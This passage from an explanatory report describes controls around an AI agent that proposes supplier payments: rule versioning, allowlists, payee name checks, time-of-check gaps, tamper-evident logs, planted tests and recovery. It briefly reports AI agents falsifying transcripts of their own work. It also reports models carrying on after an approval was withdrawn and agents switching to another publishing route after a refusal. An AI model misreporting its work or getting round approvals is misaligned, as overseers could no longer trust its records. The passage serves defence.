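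These schemes also differ in what happens when nobody replies. Singapore's banks release a held transfer automatically after 24 hours, and they send the notice through the same app or website that made the transfer, where a thief may read it. BILL's *Confirm manual vendor bank change* describes payment software that emails the supplier both sets of bank details and asks it to confirm them, but allows payments without an answer. Coinbase's *Vaults* describes a stricter rule for its older vaults, in which the 48-hour wait began only after approval from two email accounts and the customer could cancel at any time. The invented company should likewise require a clear yes from the supplier before the wait begins, and use the wait as a second chance to catch a mistake.

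Waiting would affect fairly few payments. Each supplier receives about 0.6 payments a month on average. If bank changes are unrelated to when payments fall due, a seven-day wait would affect about nine payments a month and a 30-day wait about 38. Some of these could still go to the old account if it is open. Massachusetts mails a check instead, which is safe only if the thief hasn't also changed the address.

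An emergency exception can bypass all of these checks. A caller might say that tomorrow's delivery depends on money reaching the new account today. Singapore's banks don't let customers authorize exceptions in advance, and instead rely on fixed exemptions such as recurring payments and bills from recognized organizations. The company could also define its exception beforehand as one payment of up to 5,000 euros, approved by the finance director, with no change to the master file. The verification call should stay compulsory, since it takes only minutes.

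### Changing rules and allowlists

A bad rule can do more damage than a false bank account because it can affect every payment, not just those to one supplier. The company should keep its rules and allowlists in versioned files, where each change has an author, a reviewer and a number. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a system that filters agents' requests and responses, the list in use is a snapshot. Editors work on a copy, which replaces the snapshot only after it has been tested, reviewed and rolled out.

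The reviewer should see which decisions a change would affect, as well as the changed text. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) reruns saved cases under the new version and lists the ones it would newly allow, deny or send for review. For example, raising the threshold for a manager's approval from 25,000 to 50,000 euros would change only one number in the text, but a rerun of last month's payments might show that 70 of them would no longer need that approval.

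Loosening a rule should take longer than tightening it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires one person to propose a looser policy and two others to sign it before it takes effect. Either of those two can tighten the policy immediately and tell the others afterwards.

When the monitor loads a rules file, it should check the signatures and reject the file if they are missing or wrong. An old file still has valid signatures, though, so an attacker could replace the current list with an old one that still includes a supplier the company has removed. The monitor can prevent this by rejecting any version number lower than the latest. To undo a bad change under the AAM/5C model, the company publishes the old content under a new number, so the monitor still rejects the old files.

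A correctly signed rule can still contain a mistake. The loader in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) rejects a policy with an unknown operator, a missing value or an unexpected field. A condition also fails if the fact it needs is missing, even when the condition is "not equal". Otherwise, a rule that allows payments when the bank's country is not equal to a forbidden one would also allow any payment with no country recorded.

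### Entries that expire

Each allowlist entry needs an expiry date, and renewing it should require fresh proof of who controls the item, to prevent another ForcedLeak. For a domain, the company should phone the supplier on a number it has long had on file, give them a random code to publish on the domain, and then check that it appears there. Emailing the code isn't safe, because whoever buys an expired domain may receive the supplier's mail and could then publish the code themselves.

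Gemini's *Address Book* describes similar tests for wallets. Customers in Singapore prove they control their own wallet by making a small deposit or providing a digital signature. Gemini also makes customers reauthorize their addresses when they upgrade certain accounts, so old approvals don't carry over automatically.

Approval of a tool or script should cover its contents as well as its name. Kaptein and colleagues store a hash, or fingerprint, of each agent's definition when its owner registers it, so a revised prompt or an added tool requires a new registration. The invented company could store a hash beside each entry in its tool allowlist, so a file with a permitted name but different contents would fail the check. This doesn't work for a service on someone else's server, because the operator can change the code without the company seeing it.

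### Committing to a limit in public

Someone with enough access could alter both an allowlist and the company's own record of the list's earlier contents. Hua and colleagues deal with this in their proposal for agent insurance, in which an agent's provider promises users that the agent will follow certain rules and pays them if it doesn't.

The provider writes each promise as a rule φ with settings θ, such as a list of permitted recipients or a maximum payment. It places hashes of both on a public blockchain, along with a deposit. If a user reports a violation, the provider has to give an independent verifier the settings and the record *T* of what the agent did. The verifier checks that

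*H*(θ) = *h*,

where *h* is the published hash of the settings, and then evaluates φ(*T*; θ). If someone has added a recipient since the promise, the hashes won't match and the verifier rules for the user. The provider can change the list only by registering a new promise. It can retire the old one, but must leave the deposit in place for another 30 days, and longer if a claim is open.

The commitment proves that the list hasn't changed since publication, but not that it was correct then. If a thief's account was already on the list, the commitment preserves that entry. The list may also omit an honest recipient. In one test, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address, but the system counted the email as a violation because the address wasn't on the list.

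Across three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. The detection rate rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded approvals and similar details as structured data. The system raised false alarms in about 7% of the 298 runs without a violation.

The invented company's payment limit suits this method well because it rarely changes. The master file changes about three times a day, so the company could publish a new hash after each nightly copy. An auditor could then confirm later which list the gateway had used. Publishing a hash costs little. In the researchers' tests, all the commitments for a session cost less than one US cent in total. If the company wants to keep its limit secret, it should add a random value before hashing, because outsiders could otherwise find the limit by trying likely numbers.

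### What the calls are worth

Suppose that 1 in 500 of the company's 60 monthly change requests is fraudulent. That makes 1.44 frauds a year, and at 90,000 euros each the expected loss is 129,600 euros. Calls that catch 80% of them leave a loss of 25,920 euros. At 15 euros a call, the 720 calls cost 10,800 euros. In general, the calls save

*N* × (*f* × *L* × *c* − *k*)

a year, where *N* is the number of requests, *f* the share that is fraudulent, *L* the loss from each fraud, *c* the share that the calls catch and *k* the cost of a call.

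| Case | Requests a year | Loss without calls (euros) | Loss with calls (euros) | Cost of calls (euros) | Net saving (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls catch 80% | 720 | 129,600 | 25,920 | 10,800 | 92,880 |
| Calls catch 30% | 720 | 129,600 | 90,720 | 10,800 | 28,080 |
| Ten times the requests, no extra fraud, 80% caught | 7,200 | 129,600 | 25,920 | 108,000 | −4,320 |
| Ten times the requests and the fraud, 80% caught | 7,200 | 1,296,000 | 259,200 | 108,000 | 928,800 |
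| Ten times the requests and the fraud, 30% caught | 7,200 | 1,296,000 | 907,200 | 108,000 | 280,800 |

At the current volume, the calls are worth making even if they catch only 30% of fraudulent requests, since they break even at just over 8%. The fraud rate is a bigger uncertainty than the catch rate. Calls that catch 80% break even if 1 request in 4,800 is fraudulent, and calls that catch 30% break even at 1 in 1,800.

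An agent could change this calculation by filing a request every time an invoice and the master file disagree. If requests rose tenfold without any more fraud, the calls would cost slightly more than they saved. The company should then combine duplicates and remove the agent's misreadings before a clerk calls anyone, and keep calling about the remaining requests. If fraud also rose tenfold, the calls would save far more, but the loss from undetected fraud would also be ten times as large.

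A large increase in requests would probably also make the calls less effective. At 20 minutes each, 60 calls take 20 hours a month and 600 take 200 hours, which is more than one full-time job. Staff skip checks even at ordinary volumes. The Alloa Advertiser reports that auditors sampled 20 cases at a Scottish council and found four in which staff had changed a supplier's bank details without verifying the request. At an English council, according to the Ely Standard, 10 of 12 sampled changes had missing or incomplete evidence. If the invented company skipped a fifth of its calls, it could catch 80% of fraudulent requests only if every call it made caught the fraud.

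If the share of false requests that the clerks catch fell from 80% to 30%, it would cost the company 64,800 euros a year, six times what it spends on the calls, so the real rate is worth measuring. The finance director could plant false requests and count how many the clerks catch. If they caught 16 out of 20, the true rate would probably lie between 56% and 94%, which is enough to rule out 30% but not to tell 80% from 60%.

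## Checking records against independent sources and recovering from a false one

Even a careful approval procedure will let some false records through, because a clerk can skip the call to the supplier or a thief can answer it. The invented company can catch some of these records by comparing each record with a second source. This works only if whoever falsified the record couldn't also falsify the second source.

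### Who can change both sources

A source is independent of a record if it holds the same fact and nobody who can change the record can also change the source. Keeping the two on different computers or in different departments doesn't guarantee this. In 2018, the Defense Department's payment system and the federal supplier register both listed a bank account controlled by thieves because one had copied it from the other.

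To test whether a proposed source is independent of the record, the company runs the backward search for write paths once from each, then looks for anyone who appears on both lists. The table shows this test for the packaging supplier's bank account.

| Second source | Who could make it agree with a false master file |
|---|---|
| The gateway's nightly copy | Anyone who can change the master file and wait until 02:00 |
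| The invoice | A thief who forges one, but not a clerk who secretly edits the file |
| Past payments on the company's bank statements | Almost nobody, but the statements also disagree with every honest change |
| The supplier, phoned on a long-held number | Someone who has taken over that number, or altered it on file long ago |
| The account holder's name at the receiving bank | Someone who can open an account in the supplier's name or a similar one |

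Whether a source is independent depends on who corrupted the record. A clerk who replaces a supplier's bank account with a friend's can't alter the invoices the supplier sends, so the next invoice will expose the change. But a thief who writes both the change request and the invoice can easily make them agree.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose each of two checks misses a share *q* of false accounts, and in a share *c* of cases the second merely repeats the first. In those cases, both miss whenever the first one does. In the remaining cases they miss separately, so the chance that both miss is *q*². Overall, both checks miss

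*c*·*q* + (1 − *c*)·*q*²

of the false accounts. An earlier estimate gave the company 1.44 fraudulent change requests a year. With *q* at 10%, the results are as follows.

| How often the second check repeats the first | False accounts that both miss | One gets through about every |
|---|---|---|
| Never (*c* = 0) | 1% | 69 years |
| Half the time (*c* = 0.5) | 5.5% | 13 years |
| Always (*c* = 1) | 10% | 7 years |

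A copy adds nothing, however accurate it is. A fairly poor check can be more useful than a good one if the poor one is independent. For example, a fully independent second check that missed half of all false accounts would leave 5% undetected, slightly less than the 5.5% in the middle row.

The company can estimate *c* by planting false accounts in a test copy of the system and counting how many get past both checks. If each check misses 10% and both miss the same 4%, *c* is about a third. That estimate would be rough, since even 100 planted accounts would produce only about four joint misses. The formula also treats misses as random, but a thief who knows about both checks will prepare for both, so 1% is probably optimistic.

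### Asking the bank that holds the account

Banks have traditionally sent a transfer to whatever account number the payer entered, even if the name belonged to someone else. The UK's Confirmation of Payee and the EU's Verification of Payee compare the two before the money leaves:

1. The payer enters the payee's name and account number.
2. The payer's bank sends both to the bank that holds the account.
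3. That bank compares the name with the account holder's name in its own records.
4. It replies "match", "no match" or "close match". According to PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026), differences in punctuation, word order or legal form, such as GmbH, count as a close match, and the bank then sends back the account holder's full name.
5. The payer sees the result before confirming the payment, as Artea Bankas' *Verification of Payee* explains, and decides whether to go ahead.

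In the April theft, the company would have sent the packaging supplier's name with account 9026. The bank holding that account knows who opened it, and editing the company's files can't change that name. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* says the check can stop this kind of fraud, in which a criminal uses a name the payer knows but swaps the account number.

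The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that over 320 UK organizations now offer the check. They cover more than 99% of payments on Faster Payments, the country's main system for quick transfers, and complete over two million checks a day. According to Cazenave and Hollette's *Verification of Payee*, the EU's version has been compulsory in the euro area since 9 October 2025 for standard and instant transfers. Latvia's central bank had processed 57.4 million requests by the end of February 2026.

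### How much fraud the name check prevents

The most careful estimate is from the UK and is now old. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) estimated how scams changed after the six largest banking groups introduced name checks, relative to payment firms that didn't have them. It counted only scams in which the payer is tricked into sending the money, and only the types that a name check might stop, including false invoices.

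| Period, starting in the third quarter of 2020 | Change in value | Change in number |
|---|---|---|
| To the third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| To the fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| To the first quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| To the second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

Even the results from the good periods may overstate the benefit. The regulator saw signs that fraudsters were moving to firms without the check. Those firms handled less than 5% of Faster Payments but received 15% to 20% of the value of these scams. When a scam moves, it lowers fraud at firms with the check and raises it at firms without, so the check can look effective even if total fraud stays the same. Wider coverage has since left fraudsters with fewer unchecked firms to use. But several payment firms told the regulator that criminals were also learning to persuade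 customers to ignore the warning, which wider coverage doesn't prevent.

The check had a clearer effect on honest mistakes. In its first full year at the six groups, the value of payments accidentally sent to the wrong account fell by 35%. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a newer UK study, covers refunding victims and publishing fraud data, so it doesn't update these estimates.

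European figures can't yet isolate the effect of the name check. Il Sole 24 Ore reports Bank of Italy data in which fraud on instant transfers fell by 38% from one half-year to the next. The central bank credited stronger prevention and public warnings after the new EU regulation, which includes the name check, but the check was compulsory for less than half of the later period. By contrast, Banque de France's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026) reports that French fraud by manipulation rose 34% in 2025 to 516 million euros, of which 376 million was sent by transfer. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports a rise in payment fraud overall. The check was compulsory for only the last 12 weeks of the year that both figures cover, so they are weak evidence of whether it works.

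How payers respond to warnings may be more useful to someone designing a monitor. *Atlikdami pervedimą gavote perspėjimą. Kada verta sunerimti?*, an article by Augonė, Swedbank's head of information security, reports that about half of the customers who get a warning stop, correct the details or drop the payment. In Australia, customers of one bank abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a "no match", according to Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026). These numbers show that people notice the warning, but an abandoned payment may have involved a typing mistake or an honest mismatch rather than fraud.

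### Where the name check fails

A thief can open an account under a name that differs from the supplier's only in its legal form, which may produce a close match. Honest suppliers also cause close matches, such as when they bill under a trading name. IT Finanzmagazin's *Ein Jahr Empfängerüberprüfung beim Banking* (2026), a German review of the first year of payee verification, singles out mismatches as a problem. People who see many harmless warnings will probably start to ignore them.

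Checking who owns a bank account does not show whether the owner is the company's supplier, so the check can miss an account opened for the fraud. In a 2018 theft, the thieves had a new company incorporated on 29 August, and its bank account appeared in the supplier register nine days later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. With that much preparation, a thief could register a company under almost any supplier's name.

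*Europe's Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that payee checks still depend on systems built country by country. A thief can avoid the check by using an account outside those systems, so a change to a payee account in a country without payee checks should trigger a longer review.

A close match also reveals the account holder's full name, so the gateway should run the check itself and hide the reply from the agent, just as it withholds the account number on file. It should take the name from the signed contract, since someone who can change the account in the master file may also be able to change the name. The gateway can then apply a fixed rule, with no option to click past the warning: a match lets the payment continue to the other checks, a close match goes to a person, and "no match" or no reply blocks the payment.

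The company should run the check when someone requests a bank change, while there is still time to investigate, and again before each payment.

### A record that is false for ten minutes

Even if all of these checks pass, the money can still go to a thief if the record changes during the time-of-check gap between approval and payment. Suppose the gateway approves a payment to the packaging supplier in the morning, and the payment tool looks up the account again when it sends the money. A thief who changes the account in the record between those two steps can receive the payment, then change the record back to hide the theft.

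| Time | Event | Account in the master file |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The gateway checks the payment and approves it | 4471 |
| 16:55 | Someone changes the account | 9026 |
| 17:00 | The tool looks up the account and sends the money | 9026 |
| 17:05 | The same person changes it back | 4471 |

The file was correct when it was checked, and it is correct again by that evening. The gateway's nightly copies never contain the false account.

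In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this pattern in 66 ordinary agent tasks, such as banking and office work. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something the agent had read earlier and that could have changed since. The opportunity for an attack is therefore common, though this doesn't show that attackers use it. In one set of tasks, the researchers merged the reading and acting steps into a single tool, which cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Merging works well when the agent acts right after reading, but it can't help when a payment waits hours for a manager's approval.

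Research on this problem in agents is recent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review from July, found only two papers about it. By September, *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) listed seven recent systems that move the check closer to the moment of action.

### Fixing the account number or reading it again

One remedy is to write the approved account number into the payment order, so that the tool pays that number and never looks it up. Another is to read the record again just before paying. These fail in different situations, and it is better to do both, writing the number into the order, then reading the record again and stopping if anything has changed.

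| What happens before the payment | Fix the number | Read again and pay what the file says | Fix it, and stop if the file has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief changes the account to 9026 | Pays 4471 | Pays the thief | Stops |
| The supplier really moves banks and closes 4471 | Pays a closed account | Pays the new account | Stops |
| The company blocks the supplier | Pays | Pays, unless the tool also reads the block | Stops |
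| The file was already false at approval | Pays the thief | Pays the thief | Pays the thief |

If payments wait seven working hours between approval and sending, stopping would interrupt only one or two payments a month because of honest bank changes. None of the three methods helps with the April theft, shown in the last row, so the company still needs an independent source.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives evidence that real products need both to tie each approval to an exact action and to recheck the facts behind it. The paper collects 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products have fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. Tying the approval to the exact action would prevent those. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a fact behind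 it had changed, for instance after someone rewrote the approved script. Preventing those requires checking the facts again.

Asking the agent to make that second check doesn't work well. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval or another fact changed partway through, and stated the authorization rule in the prompt. Without a notice of the change, all five usually completed the task anyway, even when one of their tools would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented this nearly every time for three of the models and less often for the other two.

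The service that carries out the action can make the check instead. In a test with coding agents, an ordinary service published software in all 12 cases where someone had withdrawn the approval, while one that made the check refused all 12. After a refusal, the agents mostly continued by publishing to a test site they had permission to use. The check added less than a thousandth of a second on average.

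The service must also check that all the facts belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a payment against an order, the buyer revises the order, and the manager approves the new version but then withdraws that second approval. If the service checks separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval refers to the current order, both checks pass even though no live approval covers the current order. The first approval passes one check, and the second passes the other.

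*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the result. Its system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the records and lets the agent use it only once. It then compares the changes the action makes with the changes someone approved, without relying on the agent to report them. In the paper's example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and an automatic rule in the database also creates a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch cancels both changes before they become permanent. On 12 business tasks, it rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault and let every correct run through.

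### A log that shows when someone has altered it

The company can detect a ten-minute change only if it keeps a history of edits that the person who made them can't rewrite. A hash chain makes alterations visible. It relies on a hash function *H*, which produces the kind of fingerprint already suggested for approved tools. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint covers the entry and the fingerprint before it:

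*h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁), *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *e*₂), *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, *e*₃).

Here is the ten-minute theft as three entries. The fingerprints are invented and shortened, since real ones are usually 64 characters long.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | 16:55, clerk 12 changes account 4471 to 9026 | – | a41c |
| *e*₂ | 17:00, payment tool sends 48,000 euros to 9026 | a41c | 7e09 |
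| *e*₃ | 17:05, clerk 12 changes account 9026 to 4471 | 7e09 | c3d2 |

If clerk 12 later edits the first entry to name a different clerk, that entry's fingerprint is no longer a41c, so the second and third entries no longer fit. Removing the second entry also breaks the chain.

But anyone who controls the whole log can change the first entry, recalculate all three fingerprints and produce a new chain with no visible fault. They can also delete the last entry, which leaves a valid chain of two. The chain proves something only to a person who noted c3d2 at the time and can compare it with the log today. If the two match, the chain proves that exactly these entries existed, in this order, when that person noted the fingerprint. It can't prove that an entry was true or that the software recorded every event.

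Someone other than the agent's operator should therefore hold a copy. The operator's administrators can usually rewrite the log, and they may want to after an embarrassing mistake. An agent may also find a way to use their accounts, and OpenAI's agents have already falsified transcripts of their own work. The invented company could send new fingerprints to its outside auditors every few minutes, since a nightly delivery would leave a full day in which someone could rewrite entries unnoticed. The auditors can detect a change with the fingerprints alone, but they would also need copies of the entries to restore any that were deleted.

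*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a tamper-evident receipt for every agent action, linking the action, its context, the decision and the outcome. For a payment monitor, the context should include the value of every record the gateway read and the version of the rule it applied. Otherwise nobody can work out later which decisions a false record affected.

### Searching the history for tampering

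With a trustworthy history, a few simple searches can find changes that got past the earlier checks.

- **A payment soon after a change.** Thieves want the money before the supplier notices. In 2018, the payment followed the last change to the bank details by 22 days, so a search that looked back only one week would have missed it.
- **A change that someone reversed.** This finds the ten-minute theft. It also finds clerks who corrected their own typing mistakes, but a payment between the two edits is hard to explain innocently.
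- **Two changes to one supplier within a month.** The 2018 thieves made two, 11 days apart. In the invented company, unrelated honest changes should produce about one such pair a month.
- **One account shared by two suppliers.** A thief may send several suppliers' money to the same place, and a dishonest employee may give a sham supplier an account that is already in use. Suppliers that belong to one group can share an account honestly, so the company can confirm those once and exclude them.

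The first search would produce too many results for a person to read carefully. With a 30-day window, it would flag about 38 payments a month, or 456 a year. If the confirmation calls already stop 80% of the fraudulent changes, only about one flagged payment in 1,600 would be a theft. A person who reads hundreds of legitimate payments is unlikely to notice a fraudulent one. The company could have software repeat the bank's name check on every flagged payment, and have a person review only those that fail it or that turn up in a second search.

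The same searches work on other records. A payment limit that someone raised and lowered on the same afternoon is worth investigating, and so is an allowlist entry that someone removed after an agent used it once.

### Planting actions that the monitor should refuse

Searches look for signs that a check has failed. Planted tests show whether it works today. The company can create a dummy supplier in the live system, with a bank account that the company itself owns, and have a test program propose one-cent payments to it:

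- A payment to the account on file, which the gateway should allow. Without this one, a gateway that refused everything would pass every test.
- A payment to a different account that the company also owns, which the gateway should refuse.
- A payment after someone has put that second account in the dummy supplier's record without a confirmation call. The account comparison will succeed, so only the independent checks can stop it.
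- A payment whose record changes between approval and sending, which the payment tool should stop.

If a test payment goes through by mistake, the money lands in the company's own account. For the third test, that account should be in a different legal name, such as a subsidiary's, or the bank's name check will rightly return a match. The clerks and the agent shouldn't know which supplier is the dummy.

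How often to test depends on how long the company can tolerate a broken check. A daily test would reveal within a day that a software update had turned off the name check, while a yearly audit could take months. The company should vary the amounts, routes and times it tests, because repeating the same test on the same code will normally give the same answer and so adds little. If the monitor wrongly allowed 5% of these varied actions, 60 tests would reveal at least one failure about 95% of the time.

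### Recovering from a record that was false for nine days

Suppose the April theft had happened with the present gateway and log in place. At 15:00 on 13 April, a clerk enters account 9026 for the packaging supplier without making the confirmation call. The gateway copies the account number at 02:00 on 14 April. On 22 April the supplier phones to ask why nobody has paid its invoice.

The company first blocks all payments to this supplier and to account 9026, and asks its bank to recall any money already sent to that account. It does this before investigating because the thief may be emptying the account.

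It then restores the last confirmed version of the record. Last night's backup can't be used because it contains the false account. The log shows that the supplier acknowledged a payment to 4471 in March, so 4471 is the last account an independent source confirmed. A clerk confirms it again by phone. At 15:00 the clerk enters it as a new version and leaves the false one in the history. The gateway copies the new version at 02:00 on 23 April.

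The next step is to find every decision made while the gateway's copy of the record was false, from 02:00 on 14 April to 02:00 on 23 April. A search based on the master file's dates would start and end 11 hours too early. The gateway allowed about 830 payments in those nine days, seven of which were working days, but it had read this supplier's account for only four of its decisions.

The company reruns those four decisions with the corrected record and the version of the rule in force at the time. It recalculates only the verdicts and sends no money.

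| Date | Proposed payment | Verdict then | Verdict now | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 6,200 euros to 4471 | Blocked | Allowed | Pays the supplier late |
| 16 April | 48,000 euros to 9026 | Allowed | Blocked | Tries to recover the money |
| 20 April | 48,000 euros to 4471 | Blocked | Still blocked | Corrects the purchase order, then pays |
| 21 April | 3,900 euros to 9026 | Allowed | Blocked | Tries to recover the money |

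The supplier had asked only about the 6,200 euros. The rerun also reveals two thefts, worth 51,900 euros, and shows that the company owes the supplier 54,200 euros. The two blocked invoices were warnings, but the person who reviewed them assumed the supplier had forgotten to update its paperwork after changing banks.

The third row shows how a false record can damage other records. The forged invoice of 16 April copied a genuine order, so when the company paid it, the purchasing system marked that order as complete. The real invoice now fails because it has no open order, even though the account is right. The company has to reopen both orders that the thief used and then run the decision again. In general, it should also find and correct every entry that resulted from the wrong decisions, and repeat the search until it finds nothing new.

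Paying the late invoices could result in paying twice, for example if a clerk pays one by hand while the gateway releases it automatically. Zhang and colleagues' one-use approvals prevent this. If the software crashes after using an approval, the approval stays used, and nobody can retry the payment until someone finds out whether the first attempt went through.

The thief may have changed other records as well. The company made about 20 bank changes in those seven working days. Phoning all 20 suppliers again would take less than seven hours and cost about 300 euros, much less than another theft would. The company should also check everything else the same clerk's account changed, including changes from before 13 April.

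A false rule would need a much wider search. If someone had raised the agent's payment limit for those nine days, the verdicts on all 830 payments would have depended on the false limit. Software can recalculate that many verdicts quickly, and people need to review only those that change. But a new verdict can't reverse an action. If a false allowlist entry had exposed customer records, the company could use the rerun only to identify which customers to warn.

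If the log is missing or someone has altered it, the company can't tell when the record became false. It has to go back to the last independent confirmation, which here is the supplier's acknowledgement in March, and rerun every decision made since. Routine confirmations are useful even when they find nothing wrong, because each one limits how far back a later recovery has to go.

Finally, the company fixes the gap that let the clerk enter an account without a call, and tries the same change on the dummy supplier. If the false account reaches the gateway again, the fix hasn't worked.
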